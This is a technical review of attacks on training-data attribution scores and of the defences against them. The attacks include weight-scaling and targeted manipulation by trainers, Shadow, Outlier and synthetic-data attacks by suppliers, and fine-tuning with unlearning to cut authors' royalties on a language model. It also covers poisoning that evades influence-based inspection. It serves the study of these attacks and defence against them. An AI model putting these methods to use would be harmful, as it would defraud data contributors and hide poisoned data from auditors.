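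The spam filter from the first section shows why extra weight can backfire. Suppose the trainer counts one of the two spam emails with the rare word ten times. The model's spam probability for that word rises from 2/3 to 11/12, so the model fits the email better and the email's gradient shrinks. The email's score falls from 10 times that of a spam email with the common word to 7.3 times. Keating and colleagues found that lowering the weight on the examples to be credited worked in their attack on a language model. The baseline's failure therefore doesn't show that simple attacks fail, because the researchers may have raised the weight when they needed to lower it.

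### Unseen test sets and easy targets

The attacker optimises the ranking for a particular test set, but whoever calculates the scores might use a different one. The researchers tested this by splitting each test set in half, running the attack on one half and computing the scores on the other. Targets ranked lower on the unseen half, so the attack was better at getting them into the top k for a large k than into first place. A secret test set therefore helps most if only the very top examples earn money. If a buyer pays the top thousand equally, a target can lose some places and still earn the same amount.

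Examples that originally ranked very high or very low were the easiest to move to the top. Their scores also changed most when the parameters changed, probably because a score is a product of several factors, so a given percentage change in one factor changes a large score more. This puts buyers at risk from sellers of mislabelled data, because the lowest-ranked examples, which harm the model most, are among the easiest to promote.

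The researchers also promoted sets of targets together, which is closer to what a supplier with many examples would want. The attack worked better when the set was large compared with the number of top places, because any member of the set could fill a place.

### Examples that can never reach the top

Even the most permissive attacks failed on some targets. This led the researchers to prove that, for logistic regression and any k, there is a combination of training set, test set and target example for which no choice of parameters puts the target in the top k.

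To see the idea behind the proof, suppose the only test email is spam, and two training emails have exactly the same words as it, one labelled spam and the other not. Whatever the parameters, the gradients of the two training emails point in opposite directions, so the one labelled spam always has positive credit and the other always has negative credit. If the training set contains k copies of the spam training email, they all rank above the non-spam email, which can therefore never enter the top k.

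The theorem gives very little protection, because it only proves that such cases exist. In this example, adding one non-spam email with the same words to the test set removes the barrier. If p is the model's spam probability for those words, the total credit of the training email labelled spam is now proportional to (1 − 2p)(1 − p), which is negative when p is above one half. The training email labelled non-spam then has positive credit, so the trainer can choose which of the two ranks higher by moving p across one half. A large test set contains many such conflicts.

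A buyer also can't use the theorem to tell which real examples are safe, because an attack that fails on an example may not have found the right parameters.

### Multiplying all the weights by a constant

In the attack on fairness, the trainer multiplies every weight by the same positive number s, which requires no target or optimiser. Logistic regression predicts a label from the sign of θᵀx, and sθᵀx has the same sign, so the scaling changes the model's confidence but not its predicted labels on any test set.

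The influence scores depend on that confidence. In the closed form for logistic regression, the factor σ(−yᵢθᵀxᵢ) becomes σ(−s yᵢθᵀxᵢ). As s grows, this factor falls towards zero for training examples that the model classifies correctly and rises towards one for those it gets wrong. The Hessian changes too, because it weights each example by σ(sθᵀxⱼ)σ(−sθᵀxⱼ), which shrinks fastest for examples far from the decision boundary.

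A new spam filter shows how uneven the effect can be. The word "prize" appears in 40 training emails, 36 of them spam, and "invoice" appears in 9, 6 of them spam. No training email contains both words. The honest model gives spam probabilities of 0.90 for "prize" and 0.67 for "invoice", and doubling the weights raises these to 0.99 and 0.80. The test email contains both words and isn't spam.

| Training email | Influence I, honest model | Influence I, weights doubled |
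|---|---|---|
| "Prize", not spam | −11.6 | −100.1 |
| "Invoice", not spam | −15.5 | −27.1 |
| "Prize", spam | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| "Invoice", spam | +7.7 | +6.8 |

A non-spam "invoice" email was scored as the most helpful kind (a negative I is helpful). After the doubling, a non-spam "prize" email is scored as almost four times as helpful. The examples' real contributions haven't changed, because the data are the same and retraining without any of these emails would have exactly the same effect as before.

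Developers often multiply a classifier's outputs by a constant to correct overconfidence, which is called temperature scaling. A trainer could therefore describe the scaling attack as calibration, so whoever calculates the scores should do so before any such step.

### The effect on fairness

To test whether the changed scores matter, the researchers used a method that Li and Liu proposed in 2022 for making models fairer. It starts from a base model and computes the influence of each training example on the test loss and on a measure of unfairness. It then looks for the smallest total of weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 that satisfy two conditions:

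Σᵢ wᵢ I_fair(zᵢ) = −f_fair and Σᵢ wᵢ I_util(zᵢ) ≤ 0.

Here f_fair is the current unfairness, I_fair is each example's influence on it, and I_util is each example's ordinary influence on the loss. The first condition cancels the estimated unfairness, and the second prevents the estimated loss from rising. The developer then trains a model from scratch on the reweighted data. The attacker changes only the base model, which changes I_util.

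The researchers ran this on three standard datasets: Adult, where the task is to predict income and the sensitive attribute is gender; Compas, where the task is to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested and the attribute is race; and German Credit, where the task is to predict credit risk and the attribute is age. They measured unfairness with the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the rate of positive predictions.

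The scaling attack raised this gap in the final model by up to 16 percentage points compared with the same procedure without an attack, while the model's accuracy stayed similar. The gap did not rise steadily with s, but the researchers point out that the attacker needs only one value of s that works.

The 16-point effect is the largest across several datasets and many values of s, so a typical attack would have a smaller one. An attacker would also have to choose s before seeing the final results. Chance could account for part of the differences on German Credit, where the final test set has only 200 people. The experiment still shows that a model can pass any accuracy test and distort the results of the next stage of a pipeline.

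### Checking that the model is at a minimum

An auditor with the training data can check directly whether the gradient of the training loss is zero, as the influence formula assumes, and the check should expose a scaled model. Let f(s) = R(sθ₀) be the training loss after multiplying the weights by s. For the models in these experiments the training loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), so f has its minimum at s = 1. Its slope,

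θ₀ᵀ∇R(sθ₀),

is therefore nonzero for every other s, and the gradient ∇R(sθ₀) can't be zero either. In the "prize" and "invoice" filter, doubling the weights changes the gradient from (0, 0) to about (0.07, 0.02). If training includes a penalty on large weights, as it did in the fairness experiments, the auditor has to include the penalty in the gradient.

The same reasoning applies to the targeted attack. A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, so its gradient is nonzero at any θ′ other than θ₀, and the attack's objective does not limit the size of that gradient.

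In practice, honest training stops slightly short of the minimum, so the auditor has to accept gradients up to some threshold. An attacker can use this allowance to move the parameters in nearly flat directions. In the earlier two-parameter model, the curvature is 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one. If the auditor's threshold is 0.001, the attacker can move the parameters by only 0.001 in the steep direction but by 0.1 in the flat one, and even the larger move raises the training loss by only 0.00005.

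That small move can still change the ranking. The loss on an input with features that are rare in the training data can have a curvature of 0.25 in the flat direction. If the test example is such an input, its gradient in that direction changes from 0.05 to 0.025 or 0.075, and the score of example b changes from 5 to 2.5 or 7.5, before counting any change in H.

A better check would be to compute H⁻¹∇R(θ′), which estimates how far the parameters are from the minimum. In this example it would be 0.1, a hundred times the gradient and much easier to notice.

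### What an attacker could still do at a minimum

A trainer whose model passes the check exactly can still choose several settings, including the strength of the penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty pulls the weights towards zero, much as multiplying them by a number below one would, but the resulting model is at the minimum of its declared training loss. The fairness experiments used penalty strengths of 2.26, 5.85 and 37 for the three datasets, so there is no obvious standard value that would make a value chosen to suit the trainer look suspicious. The trainer could also try several pre-trained networks for the frozen layers. A contract would have to fix such settings before anyone computes a score.

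An attacker has more options with deep networks. Their losses have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them, so a model trained by an honest developer may also fail the check.

Many networks also allow a change that leaves every output unchanged. In a network with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the trainer can multiply one layer's weights and biases by a positive number c and divide the next layer's weights by c. If the original model was at a minimum of the unpenalised loss, so is the new one.

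Without damping, this would not affect the influence scores, because the changes in the gradients and the Hessian cancel out. But with damping γ, the new scores equal those of the original model with a damping of γc² in the first layer and γ/c² in the second. The trainer can therefore choose how heavily to damp each layer, even if the calculator has fixed γ.

Suppose the steep direction in the two-parameter example belongs to the first layer, the flat one belongs to the second, and γ is 0.1. Example a then scores 0.91 and b scores 0.45. Rescaling the layers with c = 2 changes the scores to 0.71 for a and 1.43 for b, so b now ranks first although the model behaves exactly as before. If training includes weight decay, the check would usually detect the rescaling, because it changes the penalty.

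These examples show that an attacker could in principle move the scores while passing such a check, but not how much the attacker would gain in a real network. No published experiment appears to have tested how far the scores could move.

### Proofs of honest training

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a company prove that it trained a model correctly on a particular dataset without revealing the data or the model. The company first commits to both cryptographically, so that it can't swap them later. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which produces such proofs for deep networks trained by mini-batch gradient descent.

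Such a proof would rule out both the scaled model and the targeted attack, since neither comes from the agreed training procedure. But the company may still be able to choose the random seed. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that this lets it bias the model even if it runs every training step correctly. The company could therefore still use the earlier trick of training several models honestly and releasing the one whose influence scores give the most convenient ranking. One remedy would be to draw the seed publicly after the company has committed to the data and settings.

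Tan and colleagues instead prove that the trained model is close to the optimal one, however it was trained. The size of the statement to prove doesn't depend on the number of training steps, so this takes less computation than proving each step. The method requires a convex training problem, so it suits the linear classifiers in the influence experiments but doesn't cover deep networks. The targeted attack already stays within a fixed distance of the honest model, so the proof helps only if the distance it permits is smaller than the distance the attack needs.

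### Auditing the influence calculator

The calculator could also cheat by inventing the scores. The appendix of *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* proposes a test for this that relies on influence scores being linear in the test gradient. For a given model, each score is gₜᵀ times a vector, −H⁻¹gᵢ, that is fixed for each training example. If the model has d parameters, an auditor asks for the scores of d test examples with linearly independent gradients and solves for these vectors. The auditor then asks for the scores of d more test examples and checks that they match the scores computed from the vectors.

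The test would catch a calculator that returned arbitrary numbers, but it checks only that the scores are consistent, meaning linear in the test gradient. A dishonest calculator could multiply all of one supplier's scores by ten and still pass. The test is also impractical for large models, since even the Caltech-101 classifier would need more than 400,000 queries. Even an honest calculator would give slightly inconsistent scores if it used random batches to approximate H⁻¹.

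*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) also concerns verifying attribution scores. However, verification can't stop a dishonest trainer, because the scores in these attacks are correct for the model, which the trainer chose in order to get those scores.

The evidence for these attacks so far comes from simple models. The conference version of *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, May 2026) reports experiments on logistic regression, using image features and standard tabular fairness datasets. The loss in these models has a single minimum, so an auditor can retrain the model to find what the influence scores should be. Deep networks have no such reference point, which makes manipulation harder to prove, but the attack would also take much more computation.

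## Altered training data that earns more credit

A data supplier chooses what data to submit, but usually can't change the model or how attribution scores are calculated. If a company pays based on these scores, the supplier can alter real examples, or invent new ones, so that they score higher. Several studies since 2024 have shown that this works.

The higher score is hard to interpret. If the altered data affects the model more than the original data would have, the score is correct and the problem is the payment rule. Otherwise, the score is wrong. Only retraining the model without the data can show which is true, and few of the studies did this.

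### Payment for the top k examples

In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang and Deng consider suppliers who contribute data in rounds, for example when a company regularly updates a language model or a recommender system. In the first round, all the suppliers are honest. In the second, the company trains a new model on the old data, new data from honest suppliers and the attacker's data. Most of the training data stays the same, so the attacker can use what they learn about the first model to help predict how the second will respond.

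For each validation example (an example held out from training), the company ranks all the training examples by score and pays a fixed amount for each of the top k. The attacker's share of the money is

share = (paid places held by the attacker's examples) / (k × number of validation examples).

Junwei Deng and Jiaqi Ma proposed this rule in 2023 as a way to pay royalties for AI-generated music. It ignores examples with small effects because their scores are unreliable. K and Søgaard's results offer some support for this, because the top of their rankings was slightly more repeatable than the rest.

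However, the rule pays for large positive scores and charges nothing for large negative ones. Suppose an example needs a score above 5 to reach the top k. An ordinary example that scores 1 on each of 100 validation examples earns nothing. An example that scores 12 on fifty of them and −12 on the other fifty earns fifty payments, although its scores add up to zero. (High scores here mean helpful examples. The paper prints the formulas for influence functions and TRAK with the opposite sign, which would make the company pay for the most harmful data.)

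The attacker can't see the other suppliers' data, the validation examples, the weights or the scores, and can make only small changes to real examples.

### The Shadow Attack

An attacker can use the Shadow Attack if they know what kind of data the company uses and how it trains its models. The attacker collects similar data and uses it to train imitations of the company's model, called shadow models. They train each one on a different sample of this data plus the examples they plan to submit. The experiments used 50 shadow models.

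Ideally, the attacker would then adjust the pixels to win as many paid places as possible on the shadow models. But the number of places, like the count of dropped examples in the attack on test images, has no useful gradient, and each adjustment would require retraining every shadow model. Wang and Deng therefore maximise the sum of the scores instead of the number of places, and leave the shadow models as they are while the pixels change. They also use the gradient dot product as the score, even if the company uses a more elaborate method. The attacker then maximises

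Σₘ Σᵥ gᵥ · g(x),

where g(x) is the loss gradient of a contributed image with pixels x, gᵥ is the gradient of a stand-in validation example v, and both come from shadow model m. Ten small steps uphill were enough. Each step uses the derivative of g(x) with respect to the pixels, the same mixed derivative that Koh and Liang used to design training images that flip a prediction.

### The Outlier Attack

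The Outlier Attack requires less knowledge, because the attacker only needs to send inputs to the first-round model and see its predictions. The attacker alters each contributed example to raise that model's loss on it, while keeping the correct label. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A false label would also raise the loss, but mislabelled data is easier to detect and often gets low scores because it tends to harm the model.

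Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate the slope of the loss by trial. For pixel j, the estimate is

(ℓ(x + h eⱼ) − ℓ(x − h eⱼ)) / 2h,

where ℓ is the model's loss, h is a small number and eⱼ changes only pixel j. This takes two queries per pixel, or 1,568 for an MNIST image. For larger images, the researchers used a cheaper method that nudges one pixel at a time and keeps the change if the loss rises.

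The text attack replaced the 15 most important characters in each contributed passage. The model processes only 64 characters at a time, so this is a large change, and a spelling filter would probably detect it.

### How much the attacker's share grew

Wang and Deng tested the attacks in five settings with k = 100. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, the company trained first on 10,000 images and then on 11,000, of which 100 came from the attacker. Wang and Deng computed the final scores on the retrained model. The table shows the attacker's share with altered data as a percentage of its share with the original data.

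| Data and model | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Influence functions | 456% | 644% |
| Digits (small digit images), simple neural network | Data Shapley | 286% | 195% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | TRAK | 417% | 596% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 217% | 185% |
| Shakespeare, NanoGPT (a small language model) | TRAK | not tested | 263% |

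These are ratios, so 200% means the share doubled. The largest, 644%, is a rise from 0.98% to 6.31% of all payments. (Two of the Shadow ratios don't quite match the published shares, which imply 487% instead of 456% and 224% instead of 217%.) On CIFAR-10, the Shadow Attack still reached 206% when the attacker imitated ResNet-18 with a smaller network, ResNet-9.

In the logistic regression setting, the Outlier Attack increased the number of the attacker's images in the top 100 for 98% of the validation images. One MNIST image was in the top 100 for no validation images before the attacks, for 105 after the Outlier Attack, and for 75 after the Shadow Attack.

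As a control, the researchers added random noise of the same size in three of the settings. On MNIST, the noise barely changed the attacker's share. On CIFAR-10, it raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, more than a third of the increase the Outlier Attack produced, though the researchers describe this result as nearly identical too. The paper gives only one value for each setting, so the rise might be ordinary variation between training runs. Either way, the control provides weaker evidence on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

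### Why outliers score highly

In the closed form for logistic regression, a training example's scores are proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label for that example. If an alteration lowers the model's confidence in the correct label from 95% to 40%, that probability rises from 0.05 to 0.6. If the change to the example's features is small enough to ignore, all its scores, positive and negative, become about twelve times larger in magnitude, and the top-k rule pays for the positive ones.

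The same thing happens without an attacker. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) studied training examples that have a high loss because they partly resemble another class, using a set of text messages and a set of dog and fish photographs. For influence functions, TracIn and datamodels, the images that appeared most often in explanations were ones that even a person would struggle to classify, and each appeared in explanations for many different predictions.

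The result for datamodels matters most here because that method doesn't use gradients. It trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear formula that predicts a model's output based on which examples were in its training set. If outliers also rank highly under this method, their influence is probably real and not just a product of the gradient formula.

A company could respond by discounting outliers. Nematov and colleagues tested RelatIF, a method that penalises examples with a large effect on the model as a whole. With two examples per explanation, the average overlap between explanations of different predictions was 0.02, compared with 0.14 for ordinary influence functions. But RelatIF was much worse at finding the true cause of a prediction. The researchers had planted labelling rules in the text messages, such as that all French messages are spam, and measured the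 share of examples in an explanation that fell under the relevant rule. It was 76 to 82% for influence functions and 20 to 30% for RelatIF. Examples that follow or break an unusual rule tend to have high losses, so RelatIF discarded relevant examples along with irrelevant ones. A payment rule based on RelatIF would probably underpay honest suppliers of unusual data.

Language models add another source of outliers. As Keating and colleagues note, the paper that introduced LoGra reported that a few sequences with very large gradients can dominate the scores, because a sequence's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients.

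### Whether the altered data matters more

The Outlier Attack raises the loss on the first model, but the company computes payments using the second, which has trained on the altered data and may fit it well. Wang and Deng prove that for some models, influence scores differ little between the two. Suppose the training loss has curvature of at least m in every direction and the loss on any example changes with the parameters at a rate of at most L. Replacing one of n training examples then moves the optimal parameters by at most 4L/(mn). The gradients and the Hessian change smoothly with the parameters, so every influence score changes by an amount of order 1/n. If c examples change, the bound is of order c/n.

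The theorem explains why the attack can work but guarantees little in practice. Its hidden constant includes a factor of 1/m³, which is a million when m = 0.01, so nearly flat directions make the bound very loose. In the MNIST experiments, 1,000 of the 11,000 images were new, so c/n wasn't tiny either. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, where the only evidence comes from the experiments.

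Under the theorem's conditions, influence scores are also close to the true effect of removing an example when n is large. So if the theorem explains the attack's success, the altered example actually affects the model more. This is plausible for logistic regression on MNIST, where Koh and Liang found that the scores matched the results of retraining. The Data Shapley results also suggest this, because that method compares models trained with and without an example, and the attacker's share still rose to 286% and 195% of its original value.

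But Wang and Deng did not remove the attacker's images and retrain the model to measure the difference. For the settings that use TRAK, the results show only that the scores rose. None of the results shows that the altered images improved the model, which is presumably what the company wants to pay for.

Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, did use retraining, for a different score. The label memorization of a training example is

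P(correct label | trained with the example) − P(correct label | trained without it),

where both probabilities refer to the model's prediction for that same example. It is the retraining counterpart of self-influence. Some researchers treat examples that score highly on it as valuable, because models seem to need them to handle rare cases.

The attack treats an image's grid of pixels as a matrix and replaces it with its pseudoinverse. This turns the image on its side and inverts the strengths of its component patterns, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 become 0.1, 1 and 10. The seller needs no access to the model or to anyone else's data. Do and colleagues trained 100 models for each measurement. On MNIST, unaltered images had an average score of 0.01. The attack raised this by 0.62 when the seller altered 10 images, by 0.36 with 100 and by 0.20 with 1,000. The gain probably shrinks because the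 altered images resemble one another, so a model can learn to label each one from the others.

In this case retraining confirms that the effect is real, but the altered image only helps the model label that same image correctly. Such images don't occur in normal use, and they look obviously unnatural. Do and colleagues respond that nobody can inspect a large dataset by hand, and that odd-looking examples are sometimes useful.

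DeepFool, which changes an image just enough to make a model misclassify it, is similar to the Outlier Attack but had almost no effect on three quicker substitutes for the memorization score. Pushing an example just over the decision boundary therefore doesn't always raise its score. The Outlier Attack may succeed because it keeps raising the loss beyond that point, or because such changes affect an example's influence on other examples differently from its memorization.

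### Synthetic data in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on its own data and returns the change in the parameters, and the server averages these changes. The participants might be hospitals that divide a budget according to how much each one contributed to the model.

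Xian Gao, Bo Hui, Min-Te Sun and Wei-Shinn Ku studied a dishonest participant in this setting in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*. The attacker adds a small batch of synthetic images to its real ones. A decoder, a pre-trained network that turns a list of numbers z into images, generates the batch, and the attacker labels it with classes that are rare or missing in its own data. In each round the attacker adjusts z to minimise the sum of three terms:

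(1 − cos(g(z), g†)) + | ‖g(z)‖ − ‖g†‖ | + CE(z).

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on the synthetic batch, and g† is a reference gradient that represents normal progress. The first term aligns the directions of the two gradients, and the second matches their lengths so that the attacker's update doesn't stand out. The third is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the images recognisable as their classes.

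The attacker is supposed to estimate g† from the shared model's change in the last round. (The paper subtracts the old parameters from the new ones, but training moves against the gradient, so the attacker would have to subtract the new from the old.) However, in the description of the algorithm, g† comes from the median of the honest participants' updates, which the attacker can't see under the threat model. If the experiments also used this median, the attacker had an unrealistic advantage.

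The main evaluator was the Federated Shapley Value. It measures how much including a participant's update improves the shared model's performance, averaged over different groups of participants and added up over rounds. Each of the ten participants had about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. The attacker was the participant with the lowest credit in an honest run.

| Data and network | Attacker's credit share | Rank (10th before the attack) | Model accuracy, before and after |
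|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16.8% | 2nd | 76.8%, 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 7.6% | 6th | 70.1%, 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 11.6% | 4th | 71.6%, 69.7% |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet-18 | 7.4% | 6th | 73.1%, 72.2% |
| FashionMNIST, WRN-28-10 | 8.9% | 7th | 64.5%, 60.1% |
| FashionMNIST, VGG16 | 10.7% | 5th | 73.2%, 69.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet-18 | 9.3% | 6th | 84.1%, 81.2% |
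| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 9.5% | 7th | 75.7%, 77.7% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 12.6% | 6th | 83.5%, 81.1% |

An equal division would give each participant 10%. The researchers subtract the lowest participant's value before calculating shares, so a participant in last place starts at or near zero, and a ratio like those of Wang and Deng would be meaningless. The attacker gained in all nine settings but reached the top half of the ranking in only three. Participants who already ranked high gained little. The attacker's rank also improved in the one setting where the researchers repeated the test with a leave-one-out evaluator, which removes one participant at a time.

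Both evaluators measure changes in the shared model's performance, so the higher credit isn't simply an error in a gradient formula. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, accuracy rose by seven points, and the synthetic images may well have helped by supplying the missing classes. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the agreement. A consortium that pays for real patient records would object to synthetic ones, but it might accept them if it were paying for accuracy.

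In six of the nine settings, though, accuracy fell while the attacker's credit rose. The score can't show this drop because it compares participants within one training run, and the drop is visible only against a run without the attack. The paper calls the changes in accuracy small, but accuracy fell 4.4 points on FashionMNIST with WRN-28-10. The paper reports no variation between runs, so chance may explain some of the gains and losses.

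A simpler test gives clearer evidence of undeserved credit. In this test, the last-placed participant returned an update of normal length that just followed the reference gradient. The participant rose to seventh place with a share of 10.5%, compared with fourth place and 16.3% for the full attack. Such an update mostly repeats progress that the other participants' data had already made possible.

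The researchers also adapted the Shadow and Outlier Attacks to this setting. Starting from last place, the adapted attacks reached sixth and eighth, while the synthetic data reached fourth. These attacks target the scores of individual examples, but training and averaging can weaken their effect.

The researchers tested only one defence, geometry-based trimming, which discards updates that lie far from the others. Its F1 score, which combines the proportion of flagged participants who are attackers with the proportion of attackers who are flagged, was between 0 and 0.01. Picking one participant at random would score 0.10. A defence can do worse than chance if the attacker imitates the average update while the honest participants, who each have different classes, look unusual.

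*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an earlier attack on credit in collaborative training and proposes a scoring method, Truth-Shapley, to resist it.

### A correction for examples with high leverage

An attacker who plants a harmful example can also benefit from a score that is too low, because the example then looks unimportant to anyone who checks the data with influence functions. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) describes a simple case in which ordinary scores are much too low and a correction fixes most of the error.

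The influence formula uses the Hessian of the full training set, but removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature. Let K = nH be the Hessian of the summed loss. In logistic regression, example i contributes cᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ to K, where cᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the label +1. Its gradient gᵢ is a multiple of xᵢ, so a standard matrix identity gives

(K − cᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ gᵢ = K⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), with hᵢ = cᵢ xᵢᵀK⁻¹xᵢ.

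The correction therefore divides each ordinary score by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is high if few other examples constrain the model in the same direction. Calculating it takes little extra time once K⁻¹ is available.

In the spam filter from the first section, three emails contain the rare word, and each has a leverage of 1/3. Deleting one of the two that are spam changes the word's parameter by −0.69. The ordinary formula predicts a change of −0.50, and the corrected formula predicts −0.75. The common word appears in thirty emails, so each has a leverage of only 1/30 and the correction makes little difference.

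Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the two formulas with full retraining on image, text and audio data, using logistic regression on features from frozen networks. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect, while the corrected scores were close to it. In a test with cats and dogs, the ordinary scores ranked the removed groups in the wrong order. The difference is largest when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, and it disappears with a strong penalty on large weights.

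The poisoning test used a classifier of trucks and cars. A randomly chosen test image was given the wrong label and added to the training set, to push the model towards the wrong answer for that image. Retraining without the planted image showed that it had changed the model's output. Ordinary scores underestimated this change, and the corrected scores tracked it much more closely. The experiment didn't measure how often an inspector would have found the planted image.

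The correction increases the advantage of outliers because it multiplies the scores of high-leverage examples by the largest factor. The rare-word email's score goes from 10 times to 14.5 times that of the common-word email. If a supplier creates an example that really does have a large effect, a more accurate score will give the supplier full credit for it.

### Copies and split accounts

Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning. It corrects each example's score separately, and its accuracy guarantee assumes that the removed examples overlap little, an assumption that duplicates violate. Suppose an attacker plants the same mislabelled image twice and each copy has a leverage of 0.45. The correction multiplies each copy's score by 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. But the two copies have a combined leverage of 0.9, so the right factor for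 removing both is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

Copies also help a supplier who wants credit. Identical examples have identical influence scores, so if one reaches the top k, its copies usually do too. Suppose the spam filter's training set contains ten copies of one rare-word spam email. The model fits the copies better and they add curvature, so the score of each falls from 10 times that of a common-word spam email to 1.8 times. For the test email in the first section, every copy still ranks above all the common-word emails, so if k is at least 11, the supplier is paid for ten examples instead of one.

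Data Shapley divides credit among copies more sensibly, but a supplier can exploit it by splitting a dataset across several accounts. Suppose a model is worth 1 if it has all the data from two suppliers, and 0 otherwise. Each supplier gets 1/2. If one of them splits its data between two accounts, all three accounts are needed, so each gets 1/3 and that supplier collects 2/3 for the same data. Retraining can't expose the split, because the split doesn't change the model.

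*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proposes treating copies, paraphrases and split accounts as a single unit before calculating payments. This works only if the company can reliably recognise which data belong together.

The payer can also manipulate payments. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) reports that most individuals' Data Shapley payouts were highly sensitive to the choice of utility function, the measure of performance that Data Shapley divides among contributors. A company could therefore favour one supplier over another through its choice of utility function, without altering any data.

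## Fine-tuning a language model so that authors are credited less

A company that owes authors money based on attribution scores can lower those scores through ordinary training. In the attack that Keating and colleagues tested, the company trains its language model further on the authors' books and makes it partly forget books that are free to use. The company doesn't change the data or the score calculation, and it never sees a score. An independent party then scores the new model honestly, and the authors earn less. The targeted attack on logistic regression also changed the model, but there the trainer had to optimise the influence scores directly.

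### Why a well-learned book earns less

The loss gradient of a training example shrinks as the model learns to predict it. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next character, and let f = log(p/(1 − p)). The loss is −log p, and its gradient is

∇L = −(1 − p) ∇f.

Suppose the model gives the correct character a probability of 0.90 in both an author's passage and a free one. Further training on the author's passage raises this to 0.98, so the factor 1 − p falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Unlearning the free passage lowers its probability to 0.50, which raises its factor to 0.50. If ∇f stays the same, the free passage's score grows 25-fold relative to the author's. When only the top-ranked examples earn money, free passages then displace some of the author's. In the Outlier Attack, a supplier instead uses this effect to earn more, by making its own data harder to fit.

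The simpler version of the attack only fine-tunes the model on the authors' works. The combined version minimises

(average loss on the authors' works) − (average loss on the free works).

Training could wreck the model by increasing the loss on the free works without limit, so the researchers cap the length of the gradient from those works at a constant C. A larger C means stronger unlearning, and C = 0 leaves only the fine-tuning.

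Keating and colleagues did not report any gradient sizes, so this mechanism is still a hypothesis, although the payments did move in the direction it predicts.

### The experiment with 20 books

The researchers used NanoGPT, a language model with about 11 million parameters that predicts one character at a time from the previous 256. They trained it from scratch on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of copyright-free texts. They treated 15 of the books as payable and five as free, and repeated the experiment with five different splits.

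To calculate payments, they took ten excerpts from each book as prompts and had the model continue each one for 256 characters. They scored five positions in each of the 200 continuations and, at each position, split the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-ranked training examples.

| Model | Next-character accuracy on authors' works | Judge names the source work | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra |
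|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.681 | 0.674 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.605 | 0.824 | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| With weak unlearning (C = 0.01) | 0.580 | 0.792 | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| With strong unlearning (C = 0.1) | 0.484 | 0.821 | $0.26 | $0.60 |

The strongest version cut the authors' total payments by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. The hardest-hit author lost 88.6% under TRAK and 43.4% under LoGra.

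The original share of 72 cents doesn't show that either method was paying the right authors. Three quarters of the prompts came from payable books, so a perfect method would pay those authors about 75 cents, but so would a random one if the books were equally long. The 26 cents left after the attack are more informative, because even if they all came from continuations of payable books, about 65% of the payments for those continuations went to free books.

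A separate demonstration used a NanoGPT model trained only on the *Star Wars* screenplay and *Romeo and Juliet*. After the attack, the model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share, as calculated with TRAK, fell from 45 cents to 10 cents.

Most of the reduction depends on unlearning. Fine-tuning alone cut payments by 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra. The results have no error bars, and the researchers did not report a comparison with the same amount of further training on all 20 books, so falls of this size could be ordinary variation. Keating and colleagues argue that both steps have ordinary technical justifications, which would let a company deny intending to cut payments. That is convincing for fine-tuning on licensed books, but a company would find it harder to explain why it made its model unlearn text it could use for free.

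### Whether the company kept the value of the books

The researchers define the attack as successful only if the company still benefits from the authors' works, but their two measures of this benefit disagree.

The judge, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, received the generated text and a list of the 20 titles, and named the book the text sounded most like. Its accuracy rose from 0.674 to 0.821 under the strongest attack. But this measures how recognisable the source is, and a few characters' names can be enough to identify a book. A model that recites memorised sentences would do well on this test even if it wrote badly.

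The share of characters the model got right on held-out passages from the authors' works fell from 0.681 to 0.484. Fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy by almost eight percentage points, even though it trained the model further on the same works. Keating and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model memorises its training passages and gets worse at new ones.

Overfitting would also help to explain the lower payments. A model that has memorised a passage has a small gradient on it, even if it handles new text by the same author badly. A company that tuned the attack to avoid overfitting might therefore save less money.

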